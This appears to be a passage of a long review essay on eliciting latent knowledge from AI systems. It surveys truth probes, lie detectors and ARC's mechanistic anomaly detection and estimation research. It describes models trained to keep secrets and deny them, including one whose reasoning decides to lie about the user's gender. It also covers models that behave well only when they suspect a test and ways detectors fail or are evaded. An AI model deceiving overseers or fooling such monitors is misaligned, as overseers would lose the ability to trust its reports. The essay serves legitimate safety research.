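Some people doubt that the problem was worth isolating. In an online discussion, one sceptic compared ontology identification to the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorems are true but hardly matter in practice, because the real world is regular. A researcher who works on ontology identification agreed that simple training might produce the correct translation. They didn't want to rely on it, because machine learning has generalised well in many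 cases but has no comparable record of translating between ontologies.

They also said the concept had changed their opinion of another approach, inferring what people want by building very detailed models of human irrationality. They had thought this was probably not very practical but could at least produce a correct statement of the goal. They came to see that the statement would still be in human concepts and would need translating into the AI's. Anyone who could do that translation might as well use it for ELK directly, without modeling human irrationality.

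The human simulator also appears, in a particularly simple form, when a model is trained on human text. Suppose a language model reads a guard's log from the night of a theft. An earlier entry mentions that a repairman spent an hour alone with the camera, and the model infers that the diamond is gone. The guard hasn't noticed anything and will write "diamond still in place", so that is the most accurate prediction of the next line. Training on such text rewards the model for representing what the guard believes. The model may also represent what really happened, but people would have to look for that in its activations, because its output gives only the guard's version.

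## 2022 to 2026: experiments that look for truth inside language models

Researchers can look for gaps like the one in the guard's log by running a language model on statements they know to be true or false and checking what its activations have in common. A probe that identified the true statements regardless of the model's output would be a simple reporter that answers only yes or no.

Researchers usually train such a probe on statements labelled by people, so it may learn what people believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels.

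### Contrast-consistent search

The method starts with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". The researchers turn each question into two texts, one ending with "Yes" and one ending with "No". One text is true and the other false, but the method doesn't use information about which is which. The language model processes both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each.

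These activations will differ simply because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, the researchers subtract the average activations over all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, then do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one activation averages 5 over the "Yes" texts and 1 over the "No" texts, and for the cat question it is 5.4 and 0.7. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.4 and −0.3. The researchers hope that what remains has to do with truth.

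The probe multiplies each normalised activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. This number is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Call it $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Gradient descent then looks for weights that minimise the average over all questions of

$$\underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+,\,p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

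The consistency term is there because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term pushes the smaller of the two numbers towards 0. For a single pair, the loss works out like this:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
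| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

To answer a question, the probe averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. In the third row that gives 0.75, which counts as "yes". The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the method can sort questions into two groups but can't determine which one is "yes". Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy with each group as "yes" and kept the higher result, although they also described a way to identify the "yes" group without labels.

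The researchers tested CCS on six language models and ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the test tasks. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

In an experiment closer to ELK, the researchers began each prompt with several wrongly answered questions, which encourages a model to keep answering wrongly. This didn't affect most of the models much, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's activations still contained better answers than its output, though this is only one model, and all the models tested are primitive by the standards of 2026.

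### Other features with the same loss

Burns and colleagues justified CCS by arguing that few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent in this way. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could set $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 for every question with an odd number of words, and do the reverse for every question with an even number. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every pair, though the probe's output would depend only on whether the word count is odd or even.

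The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe. That depends on what is most prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They asked whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes had learned to detect which word had been added, some of them perfectly.

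Few real datasets contain randomly inserted words like "banana", so the next experiment instead added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues admit that these probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

That explanation doesn't fit their third experiment, where the task was to identify a text's topic. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The probes then classified new texts on which she had given no opinion. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. They seem to have found a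 small human simulator, even though CCS was designed to avoid human labels.

Two standard methods that ignore consistency were less affected than CCS by Alice's opinion of companies. In other tests, one of them, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, gave much the same answers as CCS. CCS's results therefore seem to come mostly from comparing pairs, with little contribution from the consistency term. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changed the normalisation step with the aim of reducing interference from other prominent features.

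Better normalisation may solve the banana problem, but the Alice problem is harder. Representing what many different groups believe helps a model predict internet text, and each group's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had hoped that a model would have few enough truth-like features for researchers to list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expected far too many for this to work.

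Probes trained with labels have a related problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained such probes on LLaMA 30b, using simple statements about animals, cities and other topics. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of training. When the test sentences contained "not", as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the same facts without "not" and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. CCS did no better than 57% on negated sentences, mostly because it had learned to detect the word "not".

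*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions this result. It hypothesizes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe, and repeats the negation test on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But it counts any score above chance as a success, which is a low standard for something meant to detect lies.

Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection applies even to a probe that handles negation perfectly. People can label only statements they can check, so "true" fits the labels no better than "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify". Checking for consistency doesn't distinguish these properties either, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

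They also doubted that a probe's output is always something the model believes. If your uncle were wrong about every stock he picked, you could make excellent forecasts by reversing his, but nobody would call your forecasts his beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. A probe could likewise extract accurate information that the model never uses.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Testing ELK methods properly requires a model that represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by training each of eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for instance, a model prompted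 with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 23 + 45 = 78.

The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts. In those prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ.

They measured success by the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one (a measure called AUROC, for which 0.5 is guessing). The best method, an ordinary probe trained with labels on pairs of texts like those in CCS, recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In the hardest test, the probe learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to judge the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53 there, the ceiling for Alice's hard questions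 was 0.87, and the best method scored 0.79. It therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap:

$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53} \approx \frac{3}{4}.$$

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth whichever name was in the prompt, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions, which required no labels for Bob.

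CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it trained on all the questions, as its inventors intended. So being able to use unlabelled data didn't help in this test. CCS was also sensitive to prompt wording. On one model, varying the wording cut the share of the gap it recovered from 67% to roughly zero, while the best labelled method only fell from 87% to 83%.

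This is good evidence that a model can keep track of the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that a simple probe can find that right answer. But Alice is always right, even on the hard questions, so a probe that had learned "what Alice would say" would also give the right answers. A tougher experiment would have Alice make some mistakes on the hard questions, then check whether the probe repeated them.

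### Weak teachers and strong students

In the ELK report's baseline strategy, a reporter learns from people who know less than the predictor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with small language models in place of the people. They first trained a small model on a task using correct labels. The small model then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels.

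If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that behaved like the human simulator would copy its teacher's mistakes and recover none of the gap.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
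| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when the student was not much larger than the teacher |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The last row is the discouraging one because developers use this kind of prediction to train chatbots. Results on the language questions improved when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%, but none of their methods worked on every task.

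The students did copy some mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, and when they were much larger than their teachers, their accuracy often rose and then fell during training. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. Burns and colleagues expected that with unlimited data the student would imitate its teacher perfectly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, with limits that depend on how good the teacher is and how closely the student fits the teacher's labels.

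More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging because, in the ELK report's worst cases, imitation becomes relatively more attractive as the predictor grows. But Burns and colleagues pointed out that their test may be too easy. A large language model has probably never had to predict a small model's mistakes, whereas it was trained on an enormous amount of human text and may be very good at predicting human mistakes. It was also trained on many correct human answers to questions like those in the test, so knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to bring out.

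The confidence reward has the same weakness. It reinforces whichever answer the student already assigns the highest probability, and for a model trained on human text, that could be the answer most people would give.

### Secrets that researchers train into models

Quirky models are trained to answer wrongly, but not to hide anything. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), also by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, added two more kinds of secret. One model follows a coded instruction that it won't reveal, and another answers as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing.

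A smaller language model served as the auditor and tried to guess each secret. With the best techniques, it guessed the instruction and the user's gender correctly over 90% of the time. These techniques had the audited model continue a piece of text, so they required no access to its activations. Nearly every technique failed when the auditor's prompt was a direct request for the secret word.

Methods that read the activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and then the activations may contain no trace of it. An overseer asking about a stolen diamond would have the same difficulty if the predictor could answer without working out where the diamond is. In an earlier draft, reading the activations seemed far more effective at finding the secret word because the model had trained on very little besides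 the secret, which left unusually obvious traces. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data removed most of the advantage.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to disclose information the main persona has. The second persona is a kind of reporter, so it could also learn to give answers that merely sound right to people.

These models may not really know their secrets. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still represents the sky as blue, but it may instead have changed its mind or just learned a reflex. Cywiński and colleagues had checked that their models used the secrets in other tasks, and concluded that the models knew them. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave unfamiliar tasks to the model that was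 supposed to think the user was a woman, and it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

The researchers then made 13 models from two existing ones that write out their reasoning before they answer. To check that these models held their hidden beliefs, the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. When asked about the user's gender, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this, and then denied it. The same model used feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French.

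Three of the lie detectors tested did well on models that had simply been told to lie, but much worse on these models. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
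| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that uses replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the model's reasoning, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, partly because the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the lie.

The first probe's AUROC on the trained models was 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. It got only 0.52 because the cut-off between them was in the wrong place. Someone with a single suspicious model and no confirmed lies would have trouble correcting the cut-off. In the original test, this probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues later found an error in how the released code set the cut-off, and the figure fell to 73.2% when they corrected it.

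They also tested 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, and all four detectors worked better on more capable models. An earlier study had suggested the opposite trend, because it found that such probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The new result covers only models told to lie, and nobody has shown that it holds for lies that come from training.

Cooney and colleagues think detectors like these may be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model, but they don't think any current detector could support a claim such as "there is a 95% chance that this model doesn't believe it has a certain goal". They also point out that the approach is circular, because researchers have to find out what a model believes before they can show that it is lying. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that they can already detect somehow.

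### Is there a single direction for truth?

Some of these probes carry over well to new situations and others fail completely. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests how both results could be right. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes score above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on. They carry over well between five kinds of true and false statement, but to only some tests of honesty. Yet a single probe trained on all the kinds together does well on all of them. So some directions in the activations seem to work for truth in general, and a probe trained on one kind of example may miss them.

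The same study finds that training a raw language model to be a chatbot separates sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, from other falsehoods. A probe that caught such lies before the training may miss them afterwards. This is a mild case of the problem Christiano and colleagues expected, in which further training changes the model and someone has to recheck the translation.

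*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes another way for a probe to fail while the truth is still readable. When a model behaves honestly, the true answer and the answer it is supposed to give are the same, so a probe can learn either one. The two are opposites when the model is deceptive. A probe fitted to both honest and deceptive behavior can tell the two answers apart, but fitting it requires examples of deception labeled with the correct answers.

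When a model role-plays a character with false beliefs, it says untrue things, but it isn't obvious that it is lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on such characters and reports failures. It also finds that a well-known truth probe, trained on bare factual statements, can perform poorly in ordinary chat.

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. In the ELK report's example, "the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal" is true even after the theft, so a probe that looks for falsehoods would probably not flag it. The diamond's owners would do better if they asked directly whether the diamond was still there.

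Most of these tests also use models that nobody has trained to fool the probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to read out knowledge that a model withholds, then trains a model that evades this method. It recommends combining the readout with other checks in an audit.

### MechELK

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, try to deal with the uncle problem by checking that a model uses the information a probe finds. Their method has three stages:

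1. **Locate.** Compare the activations when a question is followed by the correct answer with those when it is followed by a wrong one, and find the directions that differ most. (For this they use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a few learned directions.)
2. **Verify.** Push the activations slightly along each of these directions, and keep the ones that make the correct answer more likely.
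3. **Elicit.** Add the remaining directions to the activations and let the model answer.

The MechELK paper reports an average accuracy of 84.7% for MechELK, compared with 78.5% for CCS. These figures don't match the paper's main table, where the six results average 83.4% for MechELK and 74.0% for CCS.

A more serious problem is that the first two stages take the correct answer as an input. The method looks for whatever pushes the model towards that answer, applies it, and counts a success if the model then gives the answer. The vault's owners would have to know whether the diamond was there before they could use the method. A useful check would be to supply a wrong answer and measure how often the method "elicits" that instead. Without such a check, the result mainly shows that researchers can steer a model towards an answer they already have.

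### How a human simulator would score

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers already know the right answers, because they need them to score the results. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Mallen and colleagues considered using questions that human experts can't answer, but decided this was impractical because they couldn't have measured progress.

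The usual solution is to weaken the source of the labels and use the correct answers only for scoring. This can distinguish the truth from the opinions of Bob or a small language model, but not from what a careful, well-informed person would believe, because that person's beliefs match the truth on every scored question. A reporter that simulated such a person would notice Bob's arithmetic errors and outperform any weak teacher.

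The secret-keeping models are a partial exception. Someone who reads only the model's denials wouldn't learn the secret, so a simulation of that reader would fail to report it. This makes the secret a fair analogy for a theft that the camera misses. But the researchers planted these secrets, which are simple facts such as a word or the user's gender, unlike the tampering in the ELK report, which depends on a property of transistors that no person knows about.

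None of these experiments separates "true" from "what a human would believe" on questions that people can't check. The experiment with Alice and the companies contrasts the two most directly, and almost half of its CCS probes matched Alice's opinion rather than the correct answer. Probes trained on correct labels did well in the same experiment, but nobody has those labels in the case that matters for ELK.

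Mallen and colleagues suggest a more modest standard, under which a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the people it assists, as long as it makes different mistakes. Christiano and colleagues' emergency plan for a real vault used many different reporters for much the same reason.

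## 2022 to 2026: detecting tampering by explaining normal behaviour

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues wanted to prefer reporters whose answers were consistent for the right reason, but they couldn't define what counted as a reason. By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had dropped the reporter and based its plan on reasons. People would find out why a predictor normally expects to see a safe diamond, then check whether it expects one for the same reason in a new case. ARC called this mechanistic anomaly detection.

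The plan in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a collection of situations in which the diamond looked safe because it was safe. In these situations the predictor forecasts a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, several cameras show the same diamond from different angles, and it stays in place from one frame to the next. Something about the network's parameters must produce that pattern, and an explanation would describe how.

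Suppose the explanation is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation no longer applies. It also fails if the thief hacks the camera, because the picture no longer depends on the light. ARC argued that it fails even if the copy is identical down to the last atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas in the swap a huge disturbance happens to leave the same arrangement.

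Nobody trains this system to match human answers, so training can't produce a human simulator. Nobody has to find a node for "diamond" either, since the explanation can use whatever terms the predictor uses. But the owners learn only whether one familiar pattern has its usual cause, which is much less than they would learn from a reporter.

### Telling theft from polishing

ARC's version of anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, whereas the ordinary kind looks for unusual inputs. A strange input may go through the usual mechanism, and an ordinary-looking one may trigger a new mechanism. Let $f(x)$ measure how safe the diamond looks in the forecast for situation $x$. For a new situation $x^*$, ARC asks how much of the difference between $f(x^*)$ and the average of $f$ comes from the mechanisms that explain the ordinary variation in $f$.

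But new mechanisms can be harmless. A guard might lift the diamond off its pedestal between two camera frames, polish it and put it back. "Nothing disturbed the diamond" would then be false, just as it is after a theft. If the owners loosen the explanation to "the camera shows whatever is on the pedestal", it covers the polishing, but it also covers a fake diamond. Someone has to choose a level of detail that allows the polishing and rules out the fake, which takes some idea of what people mean by a safe diamond. The owners also can't reject every new mechanism, because they built the AI to come up with plans they wouldn't have thought of.

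ARC suggested several small tests. In one, two sensors each monitor one cell of a Game of Life grid. Throughout training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider (a small pattern that moves diagonally) has travelled from one to the other. The detector should flag cases where two separate gliders trigger the sensors with the same timing. Another test uses a language model that writes a story in which a character gets a fact wrong. The error may occur because the model lacks the fact or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. ARC also recommended testing on backdoors, secret triggers that researchers train into a model, because researchers can easily check whether a detector has caught one.

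In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built a benchmark for a problem closer to the vault, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each of its four text datasets comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, along with a language model that predicts those measurements well. The detector has to separate real successes from tampering in cases where every measurement is positive. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the maximum score. As in the probing experiments, the researchers already had the correct answers.

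### What counts as a reason

ARC wanted a *heuristic explanation* of how a large network's parameters make its diamonds persist from frame to frame. This is weaker than a proof, which ARC didn't expect anyone to find. It supports a best estimate, which a better argument can overturn. ARC's 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, builds such estimates the way mathematicians often guess, by presuming that things are unrelated and correcting for each connection they find.

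Twin primes are a good example. There are 78,498 primes below one million, or about 7.85% of the numbers in that range. For how many numbers $n$ in the same range are both $n$ and $n+2$ prime?

| What the estimate takes into account | Expected pairs |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the two numbers are unrelated | 6,162 |
| If $n$ is odd, so is $n+2$ | 12,324 |
| The two also can't be independent in whether 3 divides them | 9,243 |
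| The same for 5, 7 and every larger prime | 8,136 |
| True count | 8,169 |

The first estimate multiplies one million by 7.85% twice. Every prime except 2 is odd, so the second estimate starts with the 500,000 odd numbers and multiplies by the share of them that are prime, twice. Each later row adds a connection missing from the row above. This reasoning explains why the count is near 8,169 but doesn't prove it, and finding another connection could still change the estimate.

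The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to treat networks the same way. Researchers would start by assuming that a network's units are unrelated, then add connections until the estimate matches what the network does. The list of these connections is the explanation. ARC is betting that such a list always exists, because a result too far from the estimate to be luck must have some structure behind it. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle and acknowledges in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that a counterexample could be an obstacle to the whole approach.

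### Estimating what is too rare to observe

An explanation that supports estimates has a second use, which over time became the main one. Suppose developers have a program that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and they want to know how often it would return 1. They could run the model on random inputs and count, but a million runs would probably miss something that happens once in a billion.

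ARC's 2025 progress report, *competing with sampling*, has a simple example of how knowing the structure helps. Say the program returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each holds one time in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6}\times 10^{-6}\times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

It would take about $10^{18}$ runs to see this happen once. If the conditions are estimated separately, each takes about a million runs, so three million are enough for a rough answer.

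This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden cause can trigger all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Such a cause is the main worry with a model that might be checking for an opportunity to misbehave.

ARC tried low-probability estimation on small language models. A method inspired by heuristic explanations beat plain sampling, but ARC acknowledges that it didn't beat methods that search for inputs that cause the rare behaviour. In theory, searching can fail too, because a model might misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of a number too large for its testers to factor. The testers could never find that trigger by searching, but someone who already knew the factors could produce it.

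### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC gave itself a more definite target, which is to do at least as well as sampling without relying on it. The *competing with sampling* post states this as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Take any architecture $M$ with parameters $\theta$ that turns a pair of bit strings $(c, x)$ into a number. Then there is an estimator $G_M$ such that for all parameters $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$:

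1. $G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)$ runs in time $O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$.
2. On average over random $c$, its error is no worse than that of sampling:
$$E_c\Big[\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
3. It is mechanistic.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimator gets about as much time as 100 runs of the network, and its average squared error may be at most a hundredth of the variance of the output. Averaging 100 random runs gives the same accuracy. The context $c$ is included because $\pi$ could otherwise consist of the right answer, and $G_M$ could copy it out. A short $\pi$ has no room for the answers to many possible contexts, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

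ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. ARC researcher Michael Winer gives an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). The task is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 score +1 and 40 score −1, for a total of 20. A sampler divides by 100 and answers 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the scores are unrelated and average zero, so it still counts the unchecked numbers as zero. It divides 20 by $2^{30}$ and answers about 0.00000002.

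This is counterintuitive but useful when a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. From a thousand good responses, the sampler would estimate that the model behaves well in general. The mechanistic estimator wouldn't use those responses to predict the others without an explanation of why the model behaved well.

To refute the principle, someone would have to find an architecture for which every mechanistic estimator fails on some parameters, meaning that no short explanation lets the estimator match sampling at every tolerance. A strict refutation isn't possible while "mechanistic" is undefined, and a failed search for an estimator proves little, since a better one may exist. Individual cases are easier to test. Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure on toy examples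 would be "a huge red flag".

Even if the principle is true, it is of little use unless someone can find $\pi$. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and takes at most a constant factor longer than training does. If explaining a network took as much compute as training it, the total compute would double, which ARC would consider acceptable.

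### Random networks and the contest

ARC started with networks whose parameters are random, because they have no learned structure to explain and $\pi$ can be empty. The task is to estimate a network's average output when its inputs come from a bell curve. For one unit, this is easy to calculate without running the unit. If the unit's total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit turns negative totals into zero, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399 (here $\pi$ is the number 3.14...).

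For a whole network, ARC summarises the activations at each layer and uses that summary to estimate the summary for the next layer. The summaries consist of statistics called cumulants. The lowest cumulants are means, variances and covariances, and higher ones measure skew and how three or more units vary together. Including higher cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. A 2026 paper by ARC researchers found that this method outperforms sampling on wide networks but breaks down as they get deeper. ARC also reported solving some related problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true, and making partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

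In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened its problem to everyone in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. ARC also encouraged them to use language models. According to AIcrowd, the company that ran the contest, each entry's score was based on its squared error on the final layer, reduced if the entry used less than the permitted computation.

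| Round | Units per layer | Layers | What did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | Variants of ARC's cumulant method |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | Variants of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | Cumulant methods, on the public leaderboard in September |

Phase 1 went against ARC's expectation. The most useful account is *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, which a contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), compiled with help from a language model. One team's mechanistic entry cut the error of ARC's method by 77%, but its error on the same networks was still about eight times that of a sampling scheme with carefully chosen points.

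The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). The change worked, and analytic methods beat pure sampling by a factor of about 200, according to *Everything we tried* by 504aldo, a contestant who was around tenth at the time. 504aldo's entry had a squared error of $2.1\times10^{-8}$, compared with $3.9\times10^{-6}$ for the simpler method that ARC supplied as a baseline, and used a quarter of the permitted computation. Claude wrote all of the code, and 504aldo chose the directions. 504aldo couldn't work out how the leaders did better still.

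Those scores are provisional, because the organisers decide the prizes by re-running entries on networks nobody has seen. They also don't show that mechanistic methods win in general. ARC's method wins on networks of one shape and loses on those of another, and the organisers knew this when they picked the second shape. The conjecture probably remains plausible for random networks of moderate depth, and outsiders with AI help can probably improve ARC's algorithms quickly.

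A random network also has no knowledge to elicit. ARC starts with random networks because it thinks trained networks contain the same randomness with learned structure on top, so researchers who can't analyse the randomness can't tell whether they have understood the structure. ARC also has a collection of tiny trained networks called AlgZoo, one with only 432 parameters, and its leaders say explaining these networks would be a huge milestone.

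### The 2026 plan and the objections to it

Winer describes how the pieces are supposed to fit together for a powerful AI:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as it enters the network.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the AI will meet, to estimate something like the probability of catastrophe.
4. Train the AI to lower that estimate.

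Developers could then train against a failure that had never occurred in any test. But this training also puts pressure on the AI to fool the estimator, so the estimator has to stay accurate as the AI is optimised against it.

In 2025, David Matolcsi described obstacles to ARC's agenda, covering the search for explanations, anomaly detection and low-probability estimation. Winer mainly responds that the agenda has changed. He writes that Matolcsi's account and ARC's 2024 overview both appeared before the work on matching sampling was really under way, so they miss much of what is now central. This response is fair but incomplete, because the new principle doesn't remove several difficulties that ARC listed in its overview.

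One problem is that some of what a network knows can be explained only by the data. For example, nobody can deduce from a chatbot's parameters how often people ask it for help with homework. Winer replies that people can safely learn about the world by sampling and should reserve mechanistic analysis for the model, because gradient descent has optimised the model, but not the world, to look good to people and perhaps to fool them. ARC has spent very little time on the details, and the distinction between model and world is harder to draw for another of its examples, the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. The rules of chess determine that value completely, but training may simply have tuned the network's estimate to match how games turn out.

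In 2024 ARC thought it would probably be too hard to explain every aspect of a model well, and wanted to concentrate on behaviour that could be catastrophic. In 2026 it aims to capture all the structure a model has learned, and to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

Cryptography poses a different problem, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled like that, no analysis of the finished network could work, so the plan begins by monitoring training, while the structure is still forming. Winer thinks this would also deal with knowledge that people lack. Whenever the model learned a new fact, the estimator's advice would come to include it, so a plan that relied on unknown chemistry would still raise the estimate. That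 would cover cases like the transistor flaw in the ELK report, which defeated the human simulator. But this is still only a hope, because the explaining algorithm it depends on doesn't exist.

### Christiano's return and what remains of ELK

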